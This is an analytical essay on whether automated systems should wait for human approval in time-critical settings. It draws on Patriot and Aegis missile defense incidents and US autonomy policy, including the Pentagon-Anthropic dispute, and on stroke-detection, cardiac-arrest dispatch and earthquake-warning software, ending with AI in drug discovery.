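Defenders have much less time to hit a missile during its boost phase, while its engines are still burning and it has not yet released any decoys. This phase lasts about three to five minutes, and sensors need part of that to detect the launch and track the missile. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study for the American Physical Society, concluded that a defender would need more than a thousand interceptors in orbit to stop even one North Korean missile this way. Most of them would be too far away when the missile launched.

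A defender can make time for a human decision by putting more interceptors in orbit. Suppose a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds and detection and tracking take 60, which leaves an interceptor 120 seconds to fly. The distance it can reach is roughly proportional to its flight time, so the area it can cover is roughly proportional to the square of that time. If 1,000 interceptors were enough without a human check, a ten-second check would cut the flight time to 110 seconds and raise the number needed to about 1,190, or 1,000 × (120/110)². A 30-second check would raise it to about 1,780.

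### Firing unless someone objects

Patriot, the US Army's main defense against aircraft and shorter-range missiles, consists of a radar, a control van and several launchers. Its computer tracks objects, classifies them and ranks the threats. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the Army psychologist John Hawley describes two ways of running the system. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must order each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode is mainly for ballistic missiles, which can arrive too fast for people to handle one at a time.

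Many US warships use a combat system called Aegis. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), officers in advance write rules, known as doctrine, for which objects the ship should engage, based on details such as speed, altitude and heading. Depending on the setting, the system may recommend a shot, prepare one and wait for a person to fire, or fire by itself. The crew can also block every launch with a single switch.

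Guns such as Phalanx are a ship's last defense. Phalanx uses its own radar to find and track targets and shoots at them, but it reaches only about 1.5 kilometers. The missile in the example crosses that distance in 1.8 seconds, which is too little time for a person to usefully approve the shot. The crew decides beforehand whether to switch on automatic fire, and after that it can only stop the gun. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse enemy radar. Several rounds hit the Missouri.

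A veto adds no latency, because the system prepares to fire while the operator looks at the screen. But if the crew does not respond, the system fires, whereas in Besanson's purchasing example a manager's failure to respond counted as a refusal. This default protects a ship whose operator is confused or injured, but a friendly aircraft targeted by mistake depends on the operator noticing in time.

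### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on March 23, 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet as it descended toward its base in Kuwait. Both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered those from all over the world and were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The Tornado appeared on the Patriot crew's screen as a missile coming straight toward them. They sent a signal asking it to identify itself and got no reply, most likely because a power failure had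 disabled the jet's identification equipment without warning its crew. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the longer interval from classification to destruction at three minutes.

The Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery's radio and lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. They also had no codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that a fuller picture would probably have helped them recognize the Tornado as friendly. It also found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly,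 fire early and trust the system.

On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the computer had shown a ballistic missile, possibly because several nearby radars were interfering with one another. In Scharre's account, the battery was in automatic mode and already had permission to fire, but its launchers were on standby and could not. When the track appeared, the battery received an order to ready the launchers. The order was meant only as preparation, but the system fired as soon as they were ready.

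The MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes a third incident, in which a US jet fired on a Patriot radar. Distrust between aircraft and air defenses can also endanger people on the ground.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It found that the identification system worked poorly and that batteries shared too little information with the rest of the air defenses. It also criticized a largely automatic operating procedure that trained operators to trust the software. The coalition had flown about 41,000 sorties in range of up to 60 Patriot units. The radars had therefore observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which made even a very rare error likely to occur.

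The task force recommended giving operators more control, and the Army later improved the software that distinguishes aircraft from missiles. Britain's recommendations included a cockpit warning for every kind of identification failure and a check of each aircraft's signal after takeoff. Hawley argued in 2017 that people are poor at monitoring a system that is nearly always right, and that the Army still did not train crews well enough to recognize the system's errors.

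### When a check adds judgment

People approved the shot that destroyed the Tornado, so its loss is poor evidence for the value of human approval. They had a minute, twice the whole flight time in the ship example, and used it to confirm what the computer had told them. They had no independent information, so they had little basis for disagreeing. Even a shorter check would have been much more useful with the missing codes or a working link to headquarters.

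The inquiry's finding about waiting suggests that delay can help even if nobody uses the time to think, because a few more radar measurements could have corrected the classification. A program can do this waiting by itself, for instance by firing only if an object keeps behaving like a missile for several seconds. This uses as much slack as a human check of the same length, but it doesn't rely on a tired operator to question what the screen shows.

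People could have made the most valuable judgment before the war started. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* quotes Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, who asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft when the coalition controlled the skies. Anti-radiation missiles are usually launched from aircraft, and Iraq's air force was not flying. Commanders could therefore have ordered batteries not to fire at targets classified as anti-radiation missiles without confirmation from headquarters. Coyle also argued that a system unable to tell a plane from a missile needed much more restrictive rules.

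Giving people more time to think doesn't always help either. In July 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them as if to attack. The captain had several minutes, far more than in the ship example, and no automatic mode was responsible. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down a Super Hornet over the Red Sea, mistaking it for a missile from the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, according to New Lines Magazine. Both crew members ejected safely.

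Whether a check saves lives overall depends on how many mistakes it catches and how common false alarms are. Suppose a ten-second check prevents half of all mistaken shots, each of which would kill an aircrew of two. It then saves an average of one life per false alarm. In the ship example, the check also lowers the chance of stopping a real missile by 21 percentage points. If a hit would kill 100 sailors, an average of 21 more sailors die per real missile, so the check saves lives overall only if there are more than 21 false alarms for each real missile.

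The result changes if the missile would hit a radar and kill two people nearby. With the same loss of effectiveness, the check leads to 0.42 more deaths per real missile, and it is worthwhile if there are more than about two false alarms for every five real missiles. In Iraq, nearly every report of an anti-radiation missile was bound to be false, so the case for waiting was strong. Ballistic missiles were a real threat, so the case for firing at them automatically was stronger, even though White died because of it. But if the operator sees only what the computer sees and catches no mistakes, the check isn't worthwhile at any rate of false alarms.

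### The exception in Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is the main US policy on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but does not require a person to approve every shot. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before fielding.

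One exception covers local defense against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks." The weapon must be operator-supervised, meaning that a person can stop it before it causes unacceptable damage. It may select only materiel targets, such as missiles and drones, and it must defend an occupied installation, vehicle, ship or aircraft. A separate exception covers the defense of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles.

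This exception exists because a person may not have time to approve every shot. In a time-critical attack, approving even one may take too long. In a saturation attack, a person might have time to approve one shot but not dozens. The other conditions limit the harm from a mistake, since a defensive weapon that shoots only at objects near its own base has fewer chances to kill the wrong people than one that searches for targets across a country. These limits can fail, as they did when Patriot's computer classified a Tornado with two people inside as a materiel target.

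Weapons covered by the exception skip only the extra review by senior officials. They still need realistic testing, legal review, trained operators and clear controls for switching functions off. They must also complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for instructions. The directive moves most human judgment to the period before an attack, when the military chooses and tests the conditions for firing.

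In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and required a new review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December the January 2023 text still appeared to be the latest published version. In November, the Pentagon's technology chief still insisted on "appropriate human judgment at every level," according to the Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*.

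Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hurried revision could lead to more friendly fire. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) also said enemies might trick hastily fielded systems into hitting allies or civilians so that host countries would restrict US bases. Any rule that lets a weapon fire automatically carries this danger, because an attacker who learns the conditions for firing can imitate them. An intruder can similarly trigger false alarms to make a company isolate its own computers.

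Congress may put some of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would preserve the existing review process, require that operators be able to intervene or stop a system, and create a record of failures and near misses. Such a record would be especially useful because a few famous shootdowns can't show how often operators stop a wrong shot. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion.

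Other Pentagon documents put more emphasis on speed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. The revision anticipates systems that start actions while people monitor them, and it says future wars may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official responded that people remain involved in all critical operational decisions. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* covers a September order on drone defenses that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The order speeds up the paperwork for fielding equipment but doesn't change the rules for using it. Shortening a safety review that takes months doesn't require removing the seconds spent waiting for an operator.

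### The dispute over a hypothetical attack

The best-known argument about approval during a missile attack was over Anthropic's contract. The company prohibited the use of its AI model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. To test the first prohibition, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company would refuse to let Claude help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them.

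Albergotti (2026) was the first to report the conversation, in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. People familiar with the administration's view said Amodei had answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defense. Sources familiar with the company's view said it had offered an explicit exception for missile defense.

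*The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post story carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, gave a slightly different version. It involved a nuclear-armed intercontinental missile, and a defense official summarized Amodei's reply as an invitation to call the company and work it out. Albergotti dated the exchange to early December 2025, and the Post dated it to January. Anthropic denied this version too. No public recording or transcript shows which side is right about his answer.

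Michael's own account supports Anthropic's claim that it offered an exception, though it doesn't settle what Amodei first said. According to an Associated Press story in The Republic, Michael said on a podcast in March 2026 that Anthropic had offered exceptions for the missile example and for a swarm of drones. He said he had rejected this approach because he couldn't predict every use the military might need over the next 20 years. The Pentagon instead wanted permission for all lawful uses, in line with a policy Hegseth had set in January. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, cutting it off from defense work.

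Michael linked the dispute to Golden Dome, Trump's planned US missile shield, which would include weapons in space. He described having only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. A missile from China would take much longer to reach American territory, so the figure makes sense only as the time available for one stage of the defense, such as interception during the boost phase. Michael argued that people might be unable to distinguish the target by eye, and that firing automatically would carry little risk because the weapon would be in space and aimed at something that was attacking.

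That argument is stronger for space, where no friendly pilots fly, than for the crowded skies over Iraq. But the Patriot crew also believed their target was attacking them. A system that fires during the boost phase has little time to distinguish a missile from a rocket carrying a satellite, and a mistaken shot could escalate a crisis. Golden Dome would also defend a whole country, partly from orbit, which is hard to describe as local defense of an installation or a crewed vehicle. Read literally, the exception in Directive 3000.09 might not cover its interceptors if they fired without an operator's approval, in which case they would need the senior review.

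The example also leaves Claude's role unclear. Radar tracking and guidance require specialized software that responds in fractions of a second, while the language models in the game experiments often took several seconds to answer. GPT-6.1-sol's 19 seconds would use about a fifth of Michael's 90. A language model could be more useful before an attack, for example by testing firing rules against thousands of simulated raids, which wouldn't be urgent.

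Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the military's best-known AI project, called Anthropic's limits reasonable and judged language models not ready for fully autonomous weapons (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*). Amodei also argued that current systems were not reliable enough. This objection still applies when there is little time to respond, because a fast system that misclassifies its target can do harm before anyone can stop it.

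Still, the Pentagon would be right to reject any arrangement that required a phone call during an attack. A three-minute call would last twice as long as Michael's whole scenario, and the person answering would know less about the attack than the officers calling. Trump's memorandum now orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. That removes one way for a supplier to interfere in an emergency, but it doesn't settle how much autonomy the military should give the system.

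A contract could have settled the missile case in advance by pre-authorizing Claude's use against incoming missiles and drones, with no need to contact Anthropic. Michael objected that nobody can list every future use. That is a good objection to a list of individual scenarios, but it is weaker against a general category, and the Pentagon's own directive uses such categories to exempt supervised defenses from senior review. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive whenever it likes but needs the supplier's consent to change a contract, so the disagreement was mainly about who should control the exceptions.

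The two sides would also have needed a rule for unforeseen cases. They could have allowed any defensive use against unmanned objects immediately, with a review afterwards, and required prior agreement for weapons that attack people. The military would still have had to decide which sensors must confirm a threat before the system fires, where friendly aircraft may fly and who can switch off automatic mode. Those decisions, which don't depend on an AI company's permission, might have saved the Tornado's crew.

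## Emergency response

Natural processes determine how quickly responders must act in a stroke, a cardiac arrest or an earthquake. Unlike a network intruder, who may speed up when defenders do or flood them with false alerts, these processes do not react to the response. Researchers can therefore measure the harm from a delay and expect the figure to stay roughly valid. A hospital that slows its software does not lose to a faster rival, and the harm falls entirely on the patient.

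### Finding a blocked artery

In one of the most damaging kinds of stroke, a clot blocks a large artery that supplies the brain. Doctors can often remove the clot with a thrombectomy, in which they guide a thin tube to it through an artery, usually from the groin, and pull it out. Brain tissue keeps dying until blood flows again, so the benefit of the operation declines gradually with delay.

Software helps doctors find the stroke patients who need a procedure to reopen a blocked artery. The hospital takes an ordinary CT scan, which shows any bleeding, and then a CT angiogram, in which an injected dye makes the arteries visible. The scanner sends the images to a program trained to detect where the dye stops flowing in a large artery. If the program finds a suspected blockage, it alerts the stroke team on their phones, and they can view the images and discuss the patient in the same app. Doctors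 still confirm the blockage and decide whether to operate.

*Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* pooled 11 studies and found that AI programs detect 87 percent of blockages and correctly clear 95 percent of patients without one. If 100 of every 1,000 scanned patients have a blockage, the software finds 87, misses 13, and raises 45 false alerts. A false alert takes a few minutes of a specialist's time. A miss does little harm if a radiologist reads every scan anyway, but it could be serious if staff start to assume that no alert means no blockage.

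The best evidence on speed comes from a randomized trial at four hospitals in the Houston area, reported in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023). The hospitals turned on the software's alerts one at a time, in random order except that the teaching hospital came last. Among 243 patients, the median time from arrival to the start of the operation was 100 minutes before the alerts were turned on. After adjustment for differences between patients, the alerts cut that time by 11.2 minutes, with a margin of error from about 4 to 18 minutes.

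The trial found no clear improvement in patients' recovery. The share living independently after 90 days was 32 percent before the alerts and 42 percent after, but the trial was so small that the adjusted result is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. The death rate fell from 31 to 13 percent. Eleven minutes can hardly explain a drop that large, and the researchers had no clear explanation for it.

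### What a minute is worth

*Quantified health and cost effects of faster endovascular treatment*, a Dutch simulation study, estimates that starting a thrombectomy one minute earlier gives a patient 1.4 more days of life without disability. *Quality of life and cost consequence of delays in endovascular treatment*, a Chinese simulation study, estimates that each hour of delay loses a patient 165 healthy days. NHS England's *‘Life-changing’ AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that every 20 minutes of delay cuts the chance of full recovery by around 1 percent. In the table, this is interpreted as one percentage point, and harm is assumed to grow evenly with time.

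| Estimate | One-minute delay | Fifteen-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1.4 days without disability lost per patient | 21 days |
| China | 2.8 healthy days lost per patient | 41 days |
| England | One full recovery lost per 2,000 patients | One per 133 patients |

These figures are averages over everyone who has the operation. A one-minute delay makes no noticeable difference to most patients, but a few lose the ability to walk or speak because of it. The Dutch and Chinese models differ by a factor of two, so the figure for any one hospital is uncertain.

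The 11 minutes saved in Houston were worth about 16 days without disability per patient, by the Dutch estimate. The English estimate implies that they would raise the share of full recoveries by about half a percentage point. A trial would need tens of thousands of patients in each group to detect a change that small, so it is unsurprising that outcomes have not measurably improved. *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software* (Sarhan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled 12 studies of the program that the Houston hospitals used and found faster treatment but no clear change in deaths or in independence after 90 days.

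### Where the minutes go

Most stroke patients in England first go to a nearby hospital that can't perform a thrombectomy, and those who need one must then travel to another. *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, by Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, covers 26 hospitals that adopted the Brainomix 360 Stroke software. Patients who needed a transfer left the first hospital after a median of 128 minutes when doctors used the software and 192 minutes when they did not.

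The software probably didn't cause the whole 64-minute difference. Doctors used it for only 54 percent of patients, and they may have had to send some scans to it by hand. They would have been more likely to do so for patients who already looked like candidates for surgery, whom they would have moved faster anyway. At discharge, 47.1 percent of patients in the software group had little or no disability, compared with 45.6 percent of the others, and the same share of each group had died. Several of the researchers work for the company that sells the software, although independent analysts examined the data.

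The share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy doubled at these hospitals, from 2.3 to 4.6 percent. It rose from 1.6 to 2.6 percent at other English hospitals, though many of those hospitals had adopted similar software by then. If the software finds patients whom doctors would otherwise have missed, that may do more good than the minutes it saves. Running a few seconds slower would not reduce this benefit.

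A region of western Sweden introduced the same program at all its stroke hospitals in June 2022. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues, 2026) covers 970 patients treated before or after the change. The median time from first scan to operation fell from 47 minutes to 35, mostly because of improvements at the smaller hospitals, and patients' outcomes did not measurably change. The software produced maps of blood flow in the brain only about a minute sooner than staff had. Most of the reduction must therefore have come from quicker decisions and transfers, or from gradual changes that the study could not separate from the software's effect because it had no comparison region.

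Software cannot shorten much of the remaining delay. *CT-to-CT angiography time* found a median gap of 55 minutes between the first scan and the angiogram at smaller British hospitals, and software cannot detect a blockage until the angiogram is done. Better communication saves time without AI. In *Team Prenotification Reduces Procedure Times for Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke*, calling the treatment team before a transferred patient arrived cut the median time from arrival to operation from 74 minutes to 60. Some of the gain from AI products probably comes from the messaging and image sharing that vendors bundle with them. *AI‐based software to support mechanical thrombectomy transfer decision* found that patients at five small Polish hospitals, which had no way to send scans to specialists elsewhere, waited a median of 104 minutes before transfer, nearly half of it between the angiogram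 and the decision to operate.

### Adding a check to stroke care

In Houston, sending and analyzing the images took less than five minutes, about a twentieth of the time between a patient's arrival and the operation. If everyone waited for the alert, making this step five times slower would add as much as 20 minutes, and each patient would lose about 28 days of life without disability, based on the Dutch estimate. But doctors can read the scan themselves while the software runs, so a slow alert would mainly lose the 11 minutes that the alerts had saved.

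When outcomes worsen gradually with delay, even a short check does some harm, but very little. At 1.4 days of healthy life lost per minute, a two-second review by another AI model would lose each patient about an hour. That would be worthwhile if it prevented even one serious mistake in several thousand cases.

Requiring a second person to agree takes much longer. Some Dutch hospitals require both the neurologist and the specialist who operates to assess the images before the patient moves to the operating suite. According to *Effect of Workflow Improvements on Time to Endovascular Thrombectomy*, hospitals where either could decide alone began operations about 19 minutes sooner. Only three hospitals worked this way, so the estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could be as small as two minutes. With a 19-minute delay, each patient would lose about 27 disability-free days, so the second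 assessment would be worthwhile only if it considerably improved the choice of patients.

Hospitals sensibly let the software send an alert without approval but require a doctor to approve the operation, which carries risks and can't be undone. They could also pre-authorize reversible steps between the two, such as holding an ambulance or preparing the operating room. Ambulance crews in western Sweden wait 20 minutes at the first hospital in case the patient needs a transfer. A doctor who decides within that time usually doesn't have to find another ambulance. An approval that takes 25 minutes may therefore delay the patient by much more than five extra minutes.

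### Recognizing cardiac arrest during a call

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. Someone nearby can keep a little blood moving by pressing hard on the patient's chest, which is the main part of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). The dispatcher who answers the emergency call has to recognize the arrest from a description that may be confused, send an ambulance and talk the caller through CPR.

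*What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?* (Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the chance of survival falls by 10 percent for every minute without CPR. If each minute removes a tenth of the remaining chance, a patient who starts with a 30 percent chance has 27 percent after one minute and about 6 percent after fifteen. A minute's delay therefore matters far more in cardiac arrest than in a stroke.

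Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether software could help dispatchers at Copenhagen's emergency service recognize cardiac arrests. During live calls, a program recalculated the probability of an arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the call was randomly assigned either to a group in which the dispatcher saw an alert on the screen or to one in which the system recorded the alert but kept it hidden. Over 16 months, the trial randomized 5,242 calls. The researchers then checked a national registry to find out which patients had really had an arrest, and excluded cases such as those where CPR had begun before the call, which left 654 calls for the main comparison.

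Dispatchers recognized 93.1 percent of the cardiac arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5 percent when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognize an arrest in both groups. They recognized it 20 seconds after the software raised its alert when they could see the alert and 22 seconds after when it was hidden, so seeing it barely changed how quickly they acted.

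One reason is that the alerts were usually wrong. Because cardiac arrest is rare, even a program that correctly cleared 97.4 percent of other calls produced more than four false alerts for every real arrest it flagged. A dispatcher who knew this would sensibly keep asking questions until sure. The researchers also concluded that they should have trained the dispatchers better in using the alerts. Dispatchers recognized nine in ten of these arrests without help, which left little room for improvement. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so it could easily have missed a real gain of two or three.

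If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognized 54 more cardiac arrests but sent a full cardiac-arrest response to 1,519 more calls that were not arrests, about 28 for each additional arrest recognized. The number of ambulances traveling with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7 percent. That increase might be acceptable on a quiet night, but when every ambulance is busy, a false alarm can delay help for someone else.

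Newer research has not shown that patients benefit when software recognizes cardiac arrests. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published since 2021, and only two were randomized trials, including the one in Copenhagen. In a Swedish evaluation, software recognized arrests after a median of 72 seconds and dispatchers after 94, but the evaluation did not test whether dispatchers would act on the earlier warning. A later study found that the Danish system often missed arrests when callers described symptoms misleadingly, said the patient was breathing normally or struggled with the language, though human dispatchers may find the same calls hard.

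The second randomized trial tested software that ranked less urgent patients when there were too few ambulances. Correct prioritization rose from 62.5 to 68.3 percent, although Lee and colleagues judged the trial to be at high risk of bias. There is more time to check a ranking of patients already waiting than there is during a cardiac arrest, because the order matters only when the next ambulance becomes free.

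### After the dispatcher recognizes the arrest

Even if dispatchers had acted on every correct alert at once, the 20 seconds saved would have been a small part of the response time. In 200 Scottish calls, Farquharson and colleagues found a median of 151 seconds between recognition of the arrest and the first chest compression. Callers took 40 seconds to follow the instruction to lay the patient flat and 50 seconds to follow the instruction to begin CPR. Laying the patient flat took 136 seconds when callers feared that the patient was too heavy to move, and 33 seconds otherwise. Better coaching could therefore save more time than faster recognition.

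Travel takes longer still. *Characteristics, survival and neurological outcome in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest in young adults* gives a median of about 13 minutes from collapse to the ambulance's arrival in Sweden. During that time, a defibrillator shock becomes less likely to work. In an Amsterdam registry of 3,723 patients, *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* found that the first shock stopped the abnormal rhythm in 93 percent of patients when it came within six minutes of the call, falling to 75 percent with longer delays. AI might help by deciding when to send a drone carrying a defibrillator. One study in the review by Lee and colleagues estimated from past records that this could cut the median response time from 5.8 minutes to 3.9, but did not measure the effect in real emergencies.

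The dispatcher can check the software's suggestion without delaying anything, because the software runs during the conversation. A second AI model could also screen each alert. If that took two seconds, the software would still be about 18 seconds ahead of the dispatcher. Dispatchers might also respond more readily if the screening removed most of the false alerts.

Requiring the dispatcher to confirm the arrest before an ambulance leaves would lose the time the software saves. The service could instead pre-authorize the system to send the nearest free ambulance as soon as an alert appears. The dispatcher would keep asking questions and recall the crew if the alert is wrong. The rule could apply only while enough ambulances remain free for other patients.

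### Seconds before the shaking

An earthquake sends two main kinds of waves through the ground. Primary waves travel at about 6 kilometers per second and usually do little damage. Secondary waves, which cause much of the destructive shaking, travel at about 3.5 kilometers per second. Warning systems use this difference in speed. Seismometers near the epicenter, the point on the surface above where the earthquake starts, detect the primary waves. A program then estimates the earthquake's location and size and sends a warning, which travels almost instantly and can reach people before the secondary waves do. Most of these programs use fixed formulas and do not need advanced AI, but their designers face the same choice between letting them act at once and making them wait for a check.

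When a seismometer detects a dangerous earthquake, Japan's high-speed railways cut power to the line without waiting for human approval, and the loss of power makes the trains brake. San Francisco's BART rail network has automatically slowed its trains on earthquake warnings since 2012.

In the table's invented example, an earthquake starts 10 kilometers underground and the warning goes out six seconds later. A train is traveling at 300 kilometers per hour, and its emergency brakes slow it by 3.6 kilometers per hour every second.

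| Distance from epicenter | Warning time, automatic | Warning time after a 10-second human check | Train's speed when strong shaking arrives, automatic | Speed with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 0.4 seconds | None | 299 km/h | 300 km/h |
| 50 km | 8.6 seconds | None | 269 km/h | 300 km/h |
| 100 km | 22.7 seconds | 12.7 seconds | 218 km/h | 254 km/h |
| 200 km | 51.2 seconds | 41.2 seconds | 116 km/h | 152 km/h |

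Detecting an earthquake and sending an alert takes six seconds, while bringing a train to a full stop takes 83. Even so, each second spent on a check before braking leaves the train 3.6 kilometers per hour faster when the shaking arrives. At 50 kilometers from the epicenter, automatic braking removes about a fifth of the train's kinetic energy, and waiting for a human check eliminates that reduction.

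In this example, people within about 18 kilometers of the epicenter get no warning even without a check. A 10-second human check would extend that radius to 55 kilometers, making the area without warning nine times as large. Even a two-second check by another AI model would double the original area. A rule that takes less than a millisecond would make no practical difference.

Some trains will always be too close to an earthquake for a warning to arrive in time, so railways also need protection that doesn't depend on one. In October 2004, an earthquake in Niigata derailed a Japanese high-speed train traveling near the epicenter at about 200 kilometers per hour. None of the roughly 150 people aboard was hurt. Japanese railways later added guides and guardrails that keep a derailed train close to the track. The far larger earthquake of March 2011 began well offshore, and coastal seismometers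 triggered the brakes before the strongest shaking reached the trains. No high-speed train carrying passengers derailed.

### False and missed earthquake warnings

Acting on the first few seconds of earthquake data can lead to mistakes. In August 2013, noise from an undersea sensor coincided with a magnitude 2.3 tremor, and the Japan Meteorological Agency warned of a magnitude 7.8 earthquake, which led railways to stop trains across a wide area. On December 4, 2025, the US Geological Survey's ShakeAlert system warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened, and the warning reached phones as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area.

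A false stop does limited harm. If 20 trains with 500 passengers each stop for 15 minutes, the passengers lose 2,500 hours in total, but the trains can start again. That loss is small compared with a high-speed derailment that kills people. Frequent false alarms would do more damage if people began to ignore the warnings, although an automatic brake would still work.

Google uses the motion sensors in Android phones to detect earthquakes and send alerts. In February 2023, its system badly underestimated a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Turkey and sent its most urgent alert to only 469 phones. Google's researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that an improved version, run on the same data, would have sent that alert to 10 million phones. Large earthquakes are hard to judge early because the fault may keep breaking for a minute or more, so the first few seconds can look like the start of a smaller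 earthquake.

Waiting for more data improves the estimate but uses up the warning time of the people in most danger. A system can avoid this by sending a first warning immediately and correcting it as data arrive. Placing sensors closer to the source also gives more warning time. Japan's seafloor seismometers can detect some offshore earthquakes up to about 30 seconds sooner than seismometers on land, and a railway could use a second or two of that time to confirm the detection with another sensor.

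Engineers have to authorize the first response near an earthquake's epicenter in advance, but they can require stronger evidence for some actions than for others. Braking a train or opening a fire station's doors is easy to reverse, so a weak signal may be enough. Shutting off a city's gas supply prevents fires, but workers may need days to restore it safely, so engineers might require readings of strong shaking from several sensors. Restarting a train can wait until staff have inspected the track and a person has approved it, because a stopped train is in much less danger than a moving one.

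## Drug discovery

A new drug usually takes well over ten years to reach patients, and AI is used mostly in the first few. After that, the pace depends mainly on how quickly researchers can recruit patients and how long a treatment takes to show an effect. Slowing the AI so that its work takes hours or days longer therefore lengthens a drug project very little. But a delay of even a small percentage of such a long project can amount to weeks, during which some patients will die.

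### From target to approval

Most projects begin with a target, usually a protein that helps cause a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes how the target behaves, then make and test variants until one is good enough to become a candidate drug. The candidate goes through safety tests in animals and then three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, often in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in a modest number of patients, and phase 3 tests whether the benefit holds up in a larger group.

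| Stage | Typical time | Chance of reaching the next stage | Main work for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | 2.5 to 4 years | 51% | Ranking targets, designing molecules |
| Animal safety tests | 1 year | 69% | Predicting harmful effects |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | Planning and paperwork |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | Selecting patients, analyzing data |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | Selecting patients, analyzing data |
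| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | Drafting documents |

The figures for human trials and review come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, which the trade association BIO published in 2021. The success rates for the first two stages, and the figure of one year for animal tests, come from *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly. The average time to a candidate comes from Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*.

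Together the stages take 14 to 15 years, and about 3 percent of projects that start with a target produce an approved drug. Phase 2 eliminates the largest share of candidates, often because the target turns out not to matter much in patients. Choosing better targets could therefore be worth more than choosing them faster.

### Rentosertib

The drug rentosertib is the best test of how much time AI saves, because AI both chose its target and designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine is developing it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. Existing drugs slow the disease but do not stop it. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), about 5 million people have the disease, and half of them die within three to four years.

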